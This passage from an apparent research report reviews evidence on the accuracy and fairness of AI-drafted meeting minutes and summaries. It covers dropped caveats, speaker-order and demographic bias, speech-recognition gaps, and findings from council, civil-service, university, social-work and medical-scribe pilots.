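The wording of the prompt matters, and asking for accuracy can make summaries worse. When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, DeepSeek broadened 67% of the abstracts instead of 29%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 14% to 8%. The longer prompt in Du and colleagues' study helped all three of their models. One likely reason is that it listed what to preserve, whereas "no inaccuracies" doesn't specify whether a missing qualifier counts as one. But the two studies used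 different models and texts, so this is only a guess. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), a study of group decisions by AI agents, has a prompt that would suit minutes. It instructs the summariser to keep each piece of evidence with its "conditions and qualifiers, any uncertainty, and any disagreement between participants".

### Objections and false agreement

Researchers who study summaries of opinions have long complained that software smooths over disagreement. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tested this on film reviews, where critics often contradict each other. Some strong models, including GPT-5, reported the disagreement reasonably well, but many smaller ones did much worse with the same methods. The researchers' solution was to calculate a compromise between the critics first and have the model put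 it into words. That works for a film, but if a board votes four to one in favour, "mildly favourable" would misdescribe the result. The minutes may need to record both the decision and the dissenter.

Public consultations are closer to meetings. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well models' summaries of 1,000 written opinions represented each contributor, on a scale from 0 to 1. People who believed that most Americans disagreed with them scored lower than the rest with every model, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes life. These gaps are small, and the scores came from an automatic judge that agreed only moderately with people. The researchers noticed that such contributors often wrote things like "I'm not sure", which may have made their opinions easier to overlook. Nobody expects a summary of a thousand opinions to include every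 one, but the minutes of a five-person board could omit all the dissent by leaving out a single objection.

The most direct evidence from meetings comes from Khairy and colleagues, who tested how AI assistants answer questions about a meeting. Using 20 transcripts of design meetings, research meetings and parliamentary sessions, their software searched for questions that the assistants answered badly. It found faults in 5.2% of answers by GPT-5.2-chat and 15.3% by the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The largest category of fault was "overconfident paraphrase", at 27.3% of the total. The search concentrated on difficult questions, so ordinary users should see fewer faults. The category also doesn't separate lost conditions, doubts and objections, and the study tested answers to questions rather than minutes.

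Sometimes the false agreement exists before any software is involved. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 real working meetings with 43 participants. Software used each transcript to write multiple-choice questions about what the group had agreed, which the participants answered separately. When their answers differed, the participants judged whether the question had exposed a real but unvoiced disagreement. The best of three question-writing models found 2.89 such disagreements per meeting. Together, the three found 87, or nearly five per meeting.

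No summary could have reported these disagreements, because the transcripts contained no sign of them. Even an accurately recorded condition can hide a disagreement. When the board approves the quote "if the asbestos survey is clean", Priya may mean that the building has no asbestos, while the chair means that it has none that needs removing. The minutes would be faithful to the vote, but Priya and the chair would still disagree about whether the chair could sign the quote.

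The evidence from meetings is thin, and no published study seems to have counted how often AI-drafted minutes drop a condition from a decision or leave out a recorded objection. Common evaluation methods give researchers little reason to look for these omissions. In Du and colleagues' tests, BERTScore was around 82% in every test condition, even though the summaries changed much of the certainty the doctors had expressed. The judge that Fox and colleagues used in their production system had instructions not to flag information missing from a note. Sood and colleagues told their annotators to treat the human-written minutes as the authority on what was worth recording. Under that rule, if the secretary had left out Priya's condition, a draft that included it would have lost marks for conciseness.

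### The case for leaving caveats out

The secretary might have been right to leave things out, though, because a draft that kept every "perhaps" would be tiring to read and could hide the caveats that matter. Under Robert's Rules, secretaries deliberately leave out almost all of the doubts that members express in debate.

Many hedges also express politeness rather than doubt. If the chair says "Maybe we could move to a vote?", she is telling the board to vote. If Lena says "I'm slightly concerned about the cost" and then votes against the quote, she says "slightly" to be polite. Copying such words into the minutes can misrepresent a firm position as a weak one. A study that counts missing hedges will therefore count some good edits as errors.

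These are good arguments for cutting words and leaving out discussion, but not for dropping a resolution's condition, which even the shortest minutes have to include.

### Which caveats must stay?

A practical test is whether removing the caveat would change what anyone may or must do. If the draft drops "if the asbestos survey is clean", the chair might sign too early, so the condition has to stay. The 31 March date has to stay for the same reason. The draft can drop "maybe" from "Maybe we could move to a vote?" because the board voted anyway.

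The test applies only to statements that remain in the minutes. A secretary can leave out Tom's offer, because he didn't commit himself to anything, or she can write that he might be available. But she can't keep the offer and drop the "might", because that would give him a duty. Short minutes can therefore be as faithful as long ones, since they omit many statements along with their caveats. The summaries in the medical study, by contrast, often kept the statement and dropped the caveat.

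"Anyone" has to include the people who lost the vote. Lena's vote against the quote passes the test because it may affect her liability. The complaint she made during the debate about the cost probably doesn't, unless the board's rules give her a right to have it noted. The test is a minimum, because a board that has to show its reasons to a regulator or a court will want to record more.

Doubts about facts are the hardest to judge. Suppose a surveyor tells the board that the old pipes are "probably" sound, and the board decides not to inspect them. Dropping "probably" from the minutes doesn't change the decision, but a later board that reads "The pipes are sound" may see no reason to check them before the next winter. The minutes should keep the doubt because the decision relied on an uncertain assessment that somebody may have to revisit. A secretary who knows the building would probably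 see this, but nobody seems to have tested whether a language model would.

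## Who is left out of the record, and who is credited with too much?

If AI software tends to skip what people say halfway through a meeting, or mishears one member's accent, the members affected may be missing from the minutes month after month, although no single set looks obviously wrong. Researchers call a systematic tendency to leave out some speakers or groups inclusion bias. The most detailed evidence comes from parliamentary debates. There is much less for ordinary meetings, and hardly any of it tests the common suspicion that whoever talks most gets too much credit.

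### Scoring a summary one speaker at a time

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested five models on 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches by 708 people. The study used debates from those years because it needed each one in the original languages and in English, and the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations. Each model summarised both versions of every debate in four ways, producing 2,000 summaries.

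Ordinary overlap scores are a poor way to judge such summaries, as the researchers show with a made-up debate. John supports spending more money on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste of money, and Ringo would spend the money on pastries. The middle column below gives the usual BERTScore for four summaries of this debate, and the last column gives the researchers' own score.

| Summary | BERTScore for the whole summary | Average score per speaker |
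|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions reversed | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The usual score ranks the fair paraphrase last, below a summary that has nearly all the right words but attributes the views to the wrong people. In that summary, John opposes doughnuts and Paul wants more of them.

For each speaker, Cunningham and colleagues gave the summary to another model, Qwen3, and had it write down only what the summary attributed to that person: the issues raised, the position taken, the arguments and the proposals. They then used BERTScore to compare this reconstruction with what the person had said. If the summary doesn't mention a speaker, the reconstruction is empty and the speaker scores 0. BERTScore also separates two kinds of unfairness. Low recall means little of the speech reached the summary,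 and low precision means the summary credits the speaker with things the speech doesn't support.

Three experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate, so the first step seems reliable. The comparison step is weaker, because the fair paraphrase scores only 0.56 and the reversed positions score 0.50, so rewording still lowers the score heavily. The score is therefore better for comparing large groups of speakers than for judging whether a summary treated one person fairly. Even good summaries score well below 1, because a short summary can't contain a whole speech.

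### Speaking order

The researchers fitted a curve that predicts a speaker's score from when they spoke:

logit(score) = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x²

Here x runs from 0 at the start of the debate to 1 at the end, and the logit, log(score / (1 − score)), keeps the predicted score between 0 and 1. For Claude Sonnet 4 summarising a whole debate in one go, b₀ is −0.174, b₁ is −4.410 and b₂ is 3.311. Halfway through the debate, the right-hand side is −0.174 − 2.205 + 0.828 = −1.551, which gives a predicted score of 0.17. The predicted score for someone at the start is 0.46.

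The table gives scores calculated from the published coefficients for all five models at the start, middle and end of a debate. The last column is for a method that summarises each speech separately and then groups the summaries by theme.

| Model | Whole debate in one go | By speech, then by theme |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
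| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

When summarising a debate in one go, the Claude models favoured early speakers. Phi-4 and Gemma 3, two small open models, favoured late speakers and left out many in the middle entirely. GPT-5 had a much weaker order effect. Its scores were slightly lower for later speakers, but did not dip significantly in the middle.

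Cunningham and colleagues found that instructing models to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect on order bias in any model. With GPT-5, the instruction made the summaries less accurate overall. The implied score for someone in the middle of a debate fell from 0.42 to 0.28, perhaps because the model spread its attention too thinly.

Changing the procedure worked better. In the most successful method, the model summarised each speech under fixed headings for its issue, position, argument and proposal, then combined the entries under each heading and wrote the final summary from those four lists. This reduced the effect of speaking order for all five models, though the Claude models became fairer partly by representing early speakers less well. Combining the speech summaries without grouping them by theme gave worse results, and with Phi-4 and Gemma 3 it increased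 the advantage of speaking last. *MODS* (2025), a system for summarising documents that disagree, also takes its sources one at a time so that none can dominate, and its summaries covered more perspectives as a result.

These debates averaged about 25 speeches, most of them by people who spoke once, so losing one speech from the middle usually removed everything its speaker had said. A loss like that could leave Lena, who spoke once about the boiler, out of the minutes entirely, but it is unlikely to do the same to a board member who speaks ten times in an evening.

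### Does the middle of a meeting get lost?

Several studies have looked for the same pattern outside parliaments, with mixed results. *PoSum-Bench* (Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, 2025) tested ten small open models on 2,773 conversations, including academic meetings and sessions of American city councils. In short conversations of several hundred words, the models clearly favoured one end, usually the beginning. Their average bias score fell from around 1.4 in these conversations to 0.03 in long ones.

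That is only weak reassurance for meetings, because the score shrinks as conversations get longer. As a check, Sun and colleagues made fake summaries by copying only the first 15% of a conversation. These scored 1.48 for short conversations and 0.14 for long ones, although they were just as lopsided. The models were still less biased than the fakes in long conversations, but by a smaller margin than 0.03 suggests. The measure also compares only the beginning with the end, so a summary that drew equally on both and skipped the middle could look balanced. The researchers warn that the low scores may just mean that the models covered long conversations badly.

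Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025), in *Not Lost After All*, doubt that models neglect the middle of a text. Earlier studies traced a summary back to its source by looking for shared word sequences, which misses anything the model has rephrased. Rahimi and colleagues instead used a program that compares the meanings of sentences. On news articles where professional annotators had marked the right source sentences, 78% of its matches were correct, compared with 50% for matching pairs of words. With this method, they found no neglect of the middle, and models drew somewhat more on the later parts of a text than human summarisers did. However, none of the texts were meeting transcripts, and the models were small or old.

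The parliamentary findings could still be right, because they concern named speakers. If a draft reports Lena's remark as "Some members were worried about the cost", Rahimi and colleagues' method would count her sentence as covered, but Cunningham and colleagues' method would score her 0 because the draft attributes nothing to her. Models may well include what people say in the middle of a meeting without recording who said it.

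Newer models also seem less sensitive to where information appears. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) placed the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied that document's position. GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by only 2.1 percentage points, against 6.8 for the smallest model, and models that reason at length before answering varied even less. But finding a fact on request is easier than recognising, unprompted, that it belongs in the minutes. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested something closer to that task by having models update a summary as new documents arrived over several turns. The models cited documents from the first and last turns most often, though the effect was usually smaller in stronger models.

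Position is therefore probably a modest problem with the best current models and a serious one with small models, which an organisation might choose to keep its recordings on its own computers. It matters more when one group speaks before another. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that when Olabisi and Agrawal sorted tweets by dialect before having models summarise them, the summaries could favour whichever group came first. The same could happen in a committee where officers always present first and residents reply. However, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no meaningful order effect when 18 models summarised written opinions.

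### Languages, accents and speech impairments

In the European Parliament study, people who spoke languages with less text online tended to have lower scores than those who spoke English. The researchers used the number of Wikipedia articles in each language to estimate roughly how much of that language was in the models' training data. The gap remained when the models worked from official English translations, although the researchers had expected it to close. They suspect that the translations had already lost something, since the Parliament often translated through a third language. The scoring may also contribute to the gap, because the software that compares each reconstruction with the original speech is weaker in the smaller languages. Speaking order affected scores more than language did.

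The speeches in that study came from official transcripts, but AI minutes of an ordinary meeting start with speech recognition, which makes more mistakes with some voices than others. The best-known measurement, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020), tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when people from both groups said identical phrases, which suggests the cause is pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar. Those services have changed a lot since, so the figures don't describe today's products.

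The later study by Koenecke's group found that Whisper invented text slightly more often for people with aphasia, but it doesn't show how often the software misheard what they did say. No published test of meeting software seems to report current error rates by accent, dialect and impairment, which a board with a member who stammers would need.

An average error rate can hide such a gap. Suppose a tool gets 10% of words wrong for four members of a board and 40% wrong for the fifth, who speaks 5% of the words. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 11.5%, only 1.5 percentage points higher than it would be without her.

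The language model that writes the summary may repair some of this damage. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two competitions in transcribing conversations, notes that models can produce useful summaries from imperfect transcripts. But repairing a garbled sentence involves guessing. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) found that a summariser may complete a speaker's sentence from its context. If that context is mostly other people talking, the minutes could show a member whose speech was poorly transcribed as agreeing with them.

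### Politics and gender

Cunningham and colleagues also compared political groups, adjusting for when people spoke. Members of left-of-centre parties did better in the Claude models' summaries, and in Phi-4's only after the new procedure had stopped it from ignoring so many speakers. The difference was mainly in recall, meaning the summaries included more of what left-of-centre members said. There was little sign that the models misrepresented the other parties.

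The cause is less clear, because the researchers had no human-written summaries for comparison and didn't adjust for what the speeches contained. If left-of-centre members made more specific proposals in these debates, a fair summary might also have given them more room. The result is a good reason to check for political bias in other records, such as council minutes, but it doesn't show how large the bias would be there.

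People with unusual reasons for their views may also be represented less well. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, software picked out the written opinions least like the rest, such as one arguing that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Most models represented these opinions less well, by an average of 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. For groups of the same size chosen at random, the difference was at most 0.002.

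The best-controlled experiment on gender comes from social care in England, where over half of local authorities use language models to support social workers. Rickman (2025), a researcher at the London School of Economics, took real case notes about 617 people and made a second version of each, changing only the person's gender. Language models summarised both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries. Both versions described the same needs, so any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model's response to gender.

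According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men, and was more likely to omit women's needs or describe them in milder terms. Gemma did worse than models from 2019, but Meta's Llama 3, from the same generation as Gemma, showed no such difference. A buyer therefore can't assume that every model has this fault or that newer ones don't.

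Two other studies come slightly closer to minutes because they looked at summaries of people's own words rather than of notes about them. Baghel, Lekshmi Narayanan and Yoder studied written comments by students in university science classes in *A Fairness Analysis of Human and AI-Generated Student Reflection Summaries*. AI summaries that reworded the comments leaned towards male students' concerns, while summaries written by people, or made by copying out sentences, showed no clear bias. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) looked at how open models summarise life-story interviews. The summaries emphasised work for Black women and leisure for white women, and larger models didn't necessarily do better.

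### Do dominant speakers get too much credit?

No published study seems to isolate how talk time, rank or gender affects the space a person gets in AI-drafted minutes. Talk time probably has an effect, since someone who makes half the remarks supplies half the material. It is harder to say whether dominant speakers get more space than their remarks deserve.

Older software sometimes favoured dominant speakers by design. *Incorporating Speaker and Discourse Features into Speech Summarization* (Murray, Renals and colleagues, 2006) describes a program that used how active each speaker was to help decide what to include in summaries of academic meetings. *Using Speech-Specific Characteristics for Automatic Speech Summarization* lists a speaker's "dominance and status" among the features a summariser can use. This shortcut made some sense, because people in charge often say what matters. Current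 language models have no such explicit rule, but they can usually identify the chair from a transcript.

Errors in separating voices may add to the effect. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* describes recognition software joining a short remark to another person's longer one. When this happens, the person who made the longer remark may get credit for both. People who speak briefly are more at risk of losing credit this way than people who speak at length.

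Members might also learn to tailor what they say to the software. Bruce Schneier and Gadi Evron argue in Schneier on Security's *AI Summarization Optimization* that participants can get their version of events into the record by speaking early, repeating themselves and using phrases like "key takeaway" that match the headings in a summary. This is plausible, given how templates affect summaries, but the essay doesn't measure it. The same habits can also improve minutes if the other members get a chance to object. One reader who had taken minutes at faculty meetings for years replied that stating the takeaway aloud after each item had led to fewer arguments about the minutes later.

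But a chair could easily get less space in the minutes than her talk time would suggest, because much of what she says is procedural, such as "Shall we move on?", and a competent summariser drops it. Rank and talk time also don't always go together. Read AI, which sells meeting software, reports that managers and other staff had nearly equal airtime in its data. But these are group totals, so if there were fewer managers, each of them still talked more on average. The data also doesn't show what reached the summaries.

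Rickman's method would settle much of this. Researchers could take a meeting transcript, swap the labels "Chair" and "Member" throughout, and have the same model summarise both versions many times. If the person labelled "Chair" consistently got more space in the summaries, rank would be the cause. To test the effect of talk time, they could pad one member's remarks with repetition. Swapping "Lena" for "Liam" would test the effect of gender. These tests need no new technology, and public archives already contain plenty of transcripts.

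### A simple measure of representation

A board can check its own minutes with a simple ratio for each member:

representation = share of the attributed points in the minutes / share of the points made in the meeting

A result of 1 means the member has the same share of the minutes as of the discussion. A result above 1 means they have a larger share of the minutes, and 0 means the minutes leave them out entirely. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) uses the term "ratio fairness" for a summary that matches the proportions of its source. Its test material included US Supreme Court hearings with three to ten speakers.

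Suppose the housing co-operative's board discusses its budget, and members make 40 distinct points. The AI draft attributes ten points to named people.

| Member | Points in the meeting | Points in the minutes | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 20 (50%) | 7 (70%) | 1.4 |
| Priya | 8 (20%) | 2 (20%) | 1.0 |
| Tom | 6 (15%) | 1 (10%) | 0.67 |
| Fifth member | 4 (10%) | 0 | 0 |
| Lena | 2 (5%) | 0 | 0 |

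The chair seems to get too much credit, but that depends on whether the board counts words or points. If she spoke 70% of the words, a ratio based on words would be exactly 1.0 and show no excess credit. Counting points takes longer, and someone has to decide what counts as a separate point, but it doesn't favor people who ramble over people who speak concisely.

One meeting also proves very little about the quieter members. Lena made 5% of the points, so her proportional share of the ten in the minutes would be half a point. If the software had picked ten points at random, each with a 5% chance of being hers, it would have left her out 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The ratio becomes informative when the board adds up many meetings. The minutes of 20 similar meetings would contain 200 attributed points, and Lena could expect about ten. If she had only two, chance would be a poor explanation,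 because random selection would give her two or fewer less than 1% of the time.

The ratio doesn't show whether the attributions are right. If the draft credited the chair with one of Tom's ideas, her figure would go up and his would go down, but nobody could tell from the figures that this was a mistake. The board should also check what share of the points credited to each person were theirs. The ratio is also useless for minutes that don't say who made each point, which many boards prefer.

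### Equal space and equal accuracy

Many secretaries would object that minutes were never meant to divide space fairly. Under Robert's Rules, minutes leave out the discussion entirely. Even in fuller minutes, a treasurer presenting the accounts should get more space than a member who says "I agree". *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* uses the term "equal fairness" for giving each group the same amount of space regardless of how much it contributed. In minutes, this would mean padding the entries of quiet members and cutting the treasurer's report to match.

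This objection is right about equal space, and it also counts against aiming for a representation ratio of exactly 1. Lena's only remark about the boiler was an objection that she asked the board to note, while many of the chair's remarks just kept the meeting moving. Good minutes of that discussion would give Lena far more space than her share of the words spoken. A ratio far from 1 is therefore a reason to look at the minutes again, though the secretary may have chosen well.

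Equal accuracy is a different requirement, and it applies to minutes of any length. What the minutes attribute to Lena should be as likely to be correct as what they attribute to the chair, whatever their accents and whenever they spoke. Contributions of the same kind should also be equally likely to be included, whoever makes them. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) expresses this idea of equal inclusion as a formula. It estimates the probability that a summary covers a given document, and counts the summary as fair if that probability doesn't depend on the social group the document comes from.

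Action minutes can break this rule even though they leave out the debate. If a draft names the chair as the mover of one motion but writes "a member" for a motion Lena moved, both entries are accurate, but Lena gets less credit. A draft that records the chair's abstention but not Tom's also breaks the rule. A secretary can often catch these differences by imagining that two members had swapped places. For example, if the condition about the asbestos survey would have gone into the minutes had the chair stated it, it also belongs in the minutes when Priya states it.

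## What have workplaces and public bodies found when they used these tools?

Organisations that try AI minute-taking usually report that it saves time and that staff like it. They publish much less about whether the minutes were accurate. The most specific findings on accuracy come from social work and medicine, where the software mostly records consultations rather than group decisions.

### Minute in 22 councils

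Minute, a tool built by a British government team called the Incubator for AI (i.AI), records or imports a meeting, transcribes it and drafts a summary in a format the user chooses. In 2025, i.AI chose 25 councils from 52 applicants for a six-week pilot, and each council could put forward 25 users. Three councils dropped out after early discussions, so later accounts give the number as 22.

The Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* describes the pilot, which the association helped to run. More than 400 people used Minute, in settings including committee meetings, safeguarding reviews, procurement boards and one-to-ones. Some said it halved their note-taking time, and one council estimated that it cut the time spent recapping meetings by up to 90%, depending on the type of meeting. On average, councils rated their likelihood of recommending it at 8.5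 out of 10. Transcribing a meeting cost about 50p.

Of the 22 councils the association asked about the pilot, 41% said data-protection and other internal approvals had taken more than a month. Nearly two thirds rated their workforce's digital skills as at least a moderate barrier, and one council reported that some staff didn't know what a browser was.

Many users said the quality of their work improved, but none of these findings is an error rate, and the association doesn't report anyone comparing the drafts with recordings. Some councils may know more, because many wrote their own evaluations and the association's checklist advised them to log problems.

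The results probably also overstate the tool's performance a little. i.AI selected councils partly for how relevant their planned uses were, and the three that dropped out cited a lack of staff time and technical problems, among other reasons. Some councils also used Minute's planning template to record the outcomes of other long or complex meetings. If that template calls for a formal outcome, it could make the software more likely to report one for a meeting that reached none, as forced lists did in Barali and Paudel's experiment.

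The best-known claim about Minute is that it saves an hour for every hour-long meeting. The figure comes from early testing in central government, which i.AI summarises in *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries*. A saving of that size is plausible, since formal minutes can take much longer than an hour to write, but the figure is provisional. Full quality assurance and publication of the analysis are described as "forthcoming", and the summary omits the number of testers and meetings and whether the hour allows for checking the draft.

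i.AI also writes in *Building better frontline services* that Minute reduces errors, without giving a figure. The team does know how to measure accuracy. On the same page, it reports that experts reviewed 277 cases from an AI system that looks for problems with patients' medicines. The system raised false alarms in 17% of patients, and in only 46.9% of cases did it identify every relevant issue and recommend the right action. There is no comparable result for Minute, although ministers' private offices now use it and the Prime Minister used it to transcribe a meeting of the Council of Nations and Regions.

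### Minute's successor

The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government is turning Minute into a product called Local Transcribe. *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (July 2026) sets out the ministry's plans rather than results. The ministry is working with five councils (Birmingham, Hart, Maidstone, Trafford and Haringey) and planned to give a small group early access later in 2026. It hopes to have about 1,000 users in at least 12 councils by the end of the financial year, and to start opening the tool to other English councils in spring 2027 at the earliest.

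Local Transcribe starts with housing officers' case notes rather than committee minutes, so even good results would not show how well it records a vote. But the ministry plans to test more than the Minute pilot reported, with continuous automated checks on transcription accuracy, summary quality and bias across protected characteristics such as sex and race. An officer will have to review each draft before it enters a case record.

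The ministry also wants the automated checks to let it "move away from periodic manual reviews". That seems premature, because automatic judges missed many omissions in the tests by Fox and colleagues. If Local Transcribe often drops tenants' objections and the checker can't detect this, the results will look good every month. Reviewing a small sample by hand would show whether the checker is working.

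### Copilot in a government department

The most careful of these workplace evaluations is the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department licensed 1,000 staff to use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Teams and other office programs, from October to December 2024. About 70% of them were volunteers, and the rest were chosen at random. The department asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, and analysed 300 diaries, a response rate of 32%. Volunteers wrote 82% of the diaries.

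Transcribing or summarising a meeting was the most common use, accounting for 234 of the 1,424 tasks in the diaries. Staff estimated that Copilot saved them 1.2 hours each time. The average saving fell to 0.7 hours when the evaluators counted time as lost if nobody used the output, or if the person did the task only because they had Copilot. This adjustment may be too harsh, because a meeting summary can still be useful even if nobody would have written one without Copilot. But it shows how much a claimed saving depends on what the work is compared with.

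Of the respondents, 22% said Copilot had at some point given them false or misleading information presented as fact, 43% said it hadn't, and 11% were unsure. Most of the others didn't answer. These figures cover every use of Copilot, including emails and slides, so they don't show how often meeting summaries contained errors. They also count people instead of summaries, so someone who saw one false statement in three months counts the same as someone who saw one every day. Respondents couldn't report errors they hadn't noticed, and they might not have thought of a summary that left out a condition as false information.

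The department also tested accuracy directly by watching staff do set tasks with and without Copilot. An analyst then marked the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used it.

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 4.3 | 4 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making PowerPoint slides | 1.5 | 5 |

The evaluators left out meeting summaries because they couldn't feasibly test them this way. Copilot did well on the closest task, summarising two written reports, but that task didn't require it to transcribe speech accurately or work out whether a group had agreed. Only two or three people did each task under each condition, so the scores are rough.

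The data-analysis results still suggest that satisfied users can be wrong about how much a tool helps them. In the diaries, staff were satisfied with Copilot for at least 74% of their data-analysis tasks and estimated that it saved them 2 hours per task, which the evaluators adjusted down to 0.6 hours. In the observed sessions, however, people using Copilot were slower and less accurate than those without it. Satisfaction with meeting summaries was also high, and it may be just as poor a guide to their accuracy.

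For 48% of the meeting tasks, staff reported spending less time on quality assurance than they would have without Copilot. They may have had less to fix or checked less carefully, and the diaries can't show which. Some interviewees said they might not review an output thoroughly if they weren't going to share it.

The interviews also found a benefit that error counts don't measure. One staff member with a hearing disability could relax and take a sip of water in meetings because Copilot made it easy to look up anything they had missed.

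### Ten Cambridge committees

The University of Cambridge is testing AI on work much closer to formal minutes. Ten of its more than 200 formal committees are trialling Microsoft Copilot, Claude Team and ChatGPT Business, according to *How AI is helping reduce the burden of committee administration* (October 2026), an article from ai@cam, the university's AI programme. Experienced staff edit what the tools produce.

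Jackie Hall, a manager in the Clinical School, said the tools were "about 80% of the way there" and gave her staff a good draft to finish. That figure is her impression of how useful the drafts are, not a measure of their accuracy. A draft that needs very little editing can still misstate a decision. For example, "The board approved Northgate's quote" omits Priya's condition, which takes only six words to restore, "if the asbestos survey is clean".

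The trial aims to cut the time spent on minutes and other committee administration by more than half. Each committee meets four to eight times a year, and the team estimates that halving the time spent on minutes would save about 25 person-days a year, or between a third and two thirds of a day per meeting. This is consistent with Hall's remark that the minutes of one School council meeting can take a whole day to write.

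The team plans to track time saved and collect feedback from secretaries, chairs and subject experts on job satisfaction and other measures. The chairs and experts might well notice errors, but the article mentions no plan to count them. The university deletes recordings once staff have finalised the notes. This protects people who spoke frankly, but anyone who wants to compare the minutes with the discussion has to do so before then.

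### What social workers found in their records

In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, published *Scribe and Prejudice*, a study of AI transcription in social work. It covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, with interviews from spring to autumn 2025, according to the social-care advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026). One of the researchers, Oliver Bruff, presented the findings at a webinar, transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care*. He said the study consisted of 39 interviews, mostly with social workers and the rest with managers and technical experts.

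The tools in this study mainly turned conversations with adults, children and families into care records. These conversations were consultations with no formal motions to record, although some social workers also used the tools in internal meetings.

Most interviewees said the tools saved time, from a couple of minutes here and there to half the time they spent writing documents. Some said they could finish work at a normal hour for the first time in years. But even enthusiastic users had found errors. One AI-generated record described symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had mentioned, and the social worker removed the passage before the record reached the authority's system. Other records contained the wrong people's names, or included details about the weather or a pet when the important matter was that a child's parents were having distressing arguments.

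Local authorities made social workers responsible for catching these errors, but there was little agreement about what a proper check involved. Some social workers read a draft for two minutes and pasted it into the system. Others went through it line by line and saved no time, so "a human reviews every draft" can mean very different amounts of work. Nobody admitted to letting an error through, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. The study included too few interviews to show how common such errors are.

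Parker (2026), an associate director of the institute, adds in *Scribe and prejudice*, an article about the study, that a reviewer may miss a slight but persistent gender bias more easily than a plainly false statement. A social worker who reads one record at a time has little chance of noticing a pattern like the one Rickman found in Gemma's summaries.

Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, a large rural area of Scotland, also spoke at the webinar. His council trained 1,100 staff to use a tool called Magic Notes, and about 300 now use it regularly, including for team meetings and meetings to plan a child's care. In the pilot team, it saved up to nine hours of administration a week. Morgan said that records had become more detailed and accurate and that staff must edit every note, but he gave no error count. After a year of full use, the council will repeat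 an earlier study of how staff spend their time.

Whether anyone checks the records also matters to the people in them. Jed Meers, a legal researcher at the University of York, described an experiment in which carers read one of three versions of a care assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool wrote the summary and a social worker checked it. The third also used an AI summary but didn't mention a check, and carers rated the process lower on nearly every measure than when there was one. They rated the checked AI version higher than handwritten notes on some measures, such as transparency, and lower on others, such as privacy. People seem willing to accept these tools on the understanding that someone reviews the output, but in practice that review may take only two minutes.

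### Ontario's tests of medical scribes

Ontario has tested many more products than the other public bodies described here, but on only two recordings. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, wanted a list of approved AI scribes that doctors and other health workers could buy. It gave every bidder the same recordings, both of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) later reviewed the assessors' comments on the 20 vendors that Supply Ontario approved. Like the social work study, this test covered records of consultations, not group decisions.

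| Problem in the notes | Approved vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented information or treatment suggestions | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key mental-health details in at least one test | 17 |
| Missed such details, fully or partly, in both tests | 6 |

Some of the invented content resembles false action items in minutes. Some notes included blood tests and therapy referrals that nobody had mentioned in the recordings. Others contained the statement "no masses found", though nobody had discussed masses.

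These figures are shares of vendors, not of notes, so "12 out of 20" doesn't mean that scribes get the drug wrong 60% of the time. The test used only two recordings, so one hard-to-hear drug name could account for all 12 failures. The three-scribe audit by Fox and colleagues used far more consultations and is a better guide to how errors vary between conversations. However, Supply Ontario let vendors produce their notes unobserved and submit them afterwards. The vendors attested that they hadn't edited the notes, but the auditor points out that they could have processed the recordings several times. If any vendor picked its best attempt, its product does worse than the test suggests.

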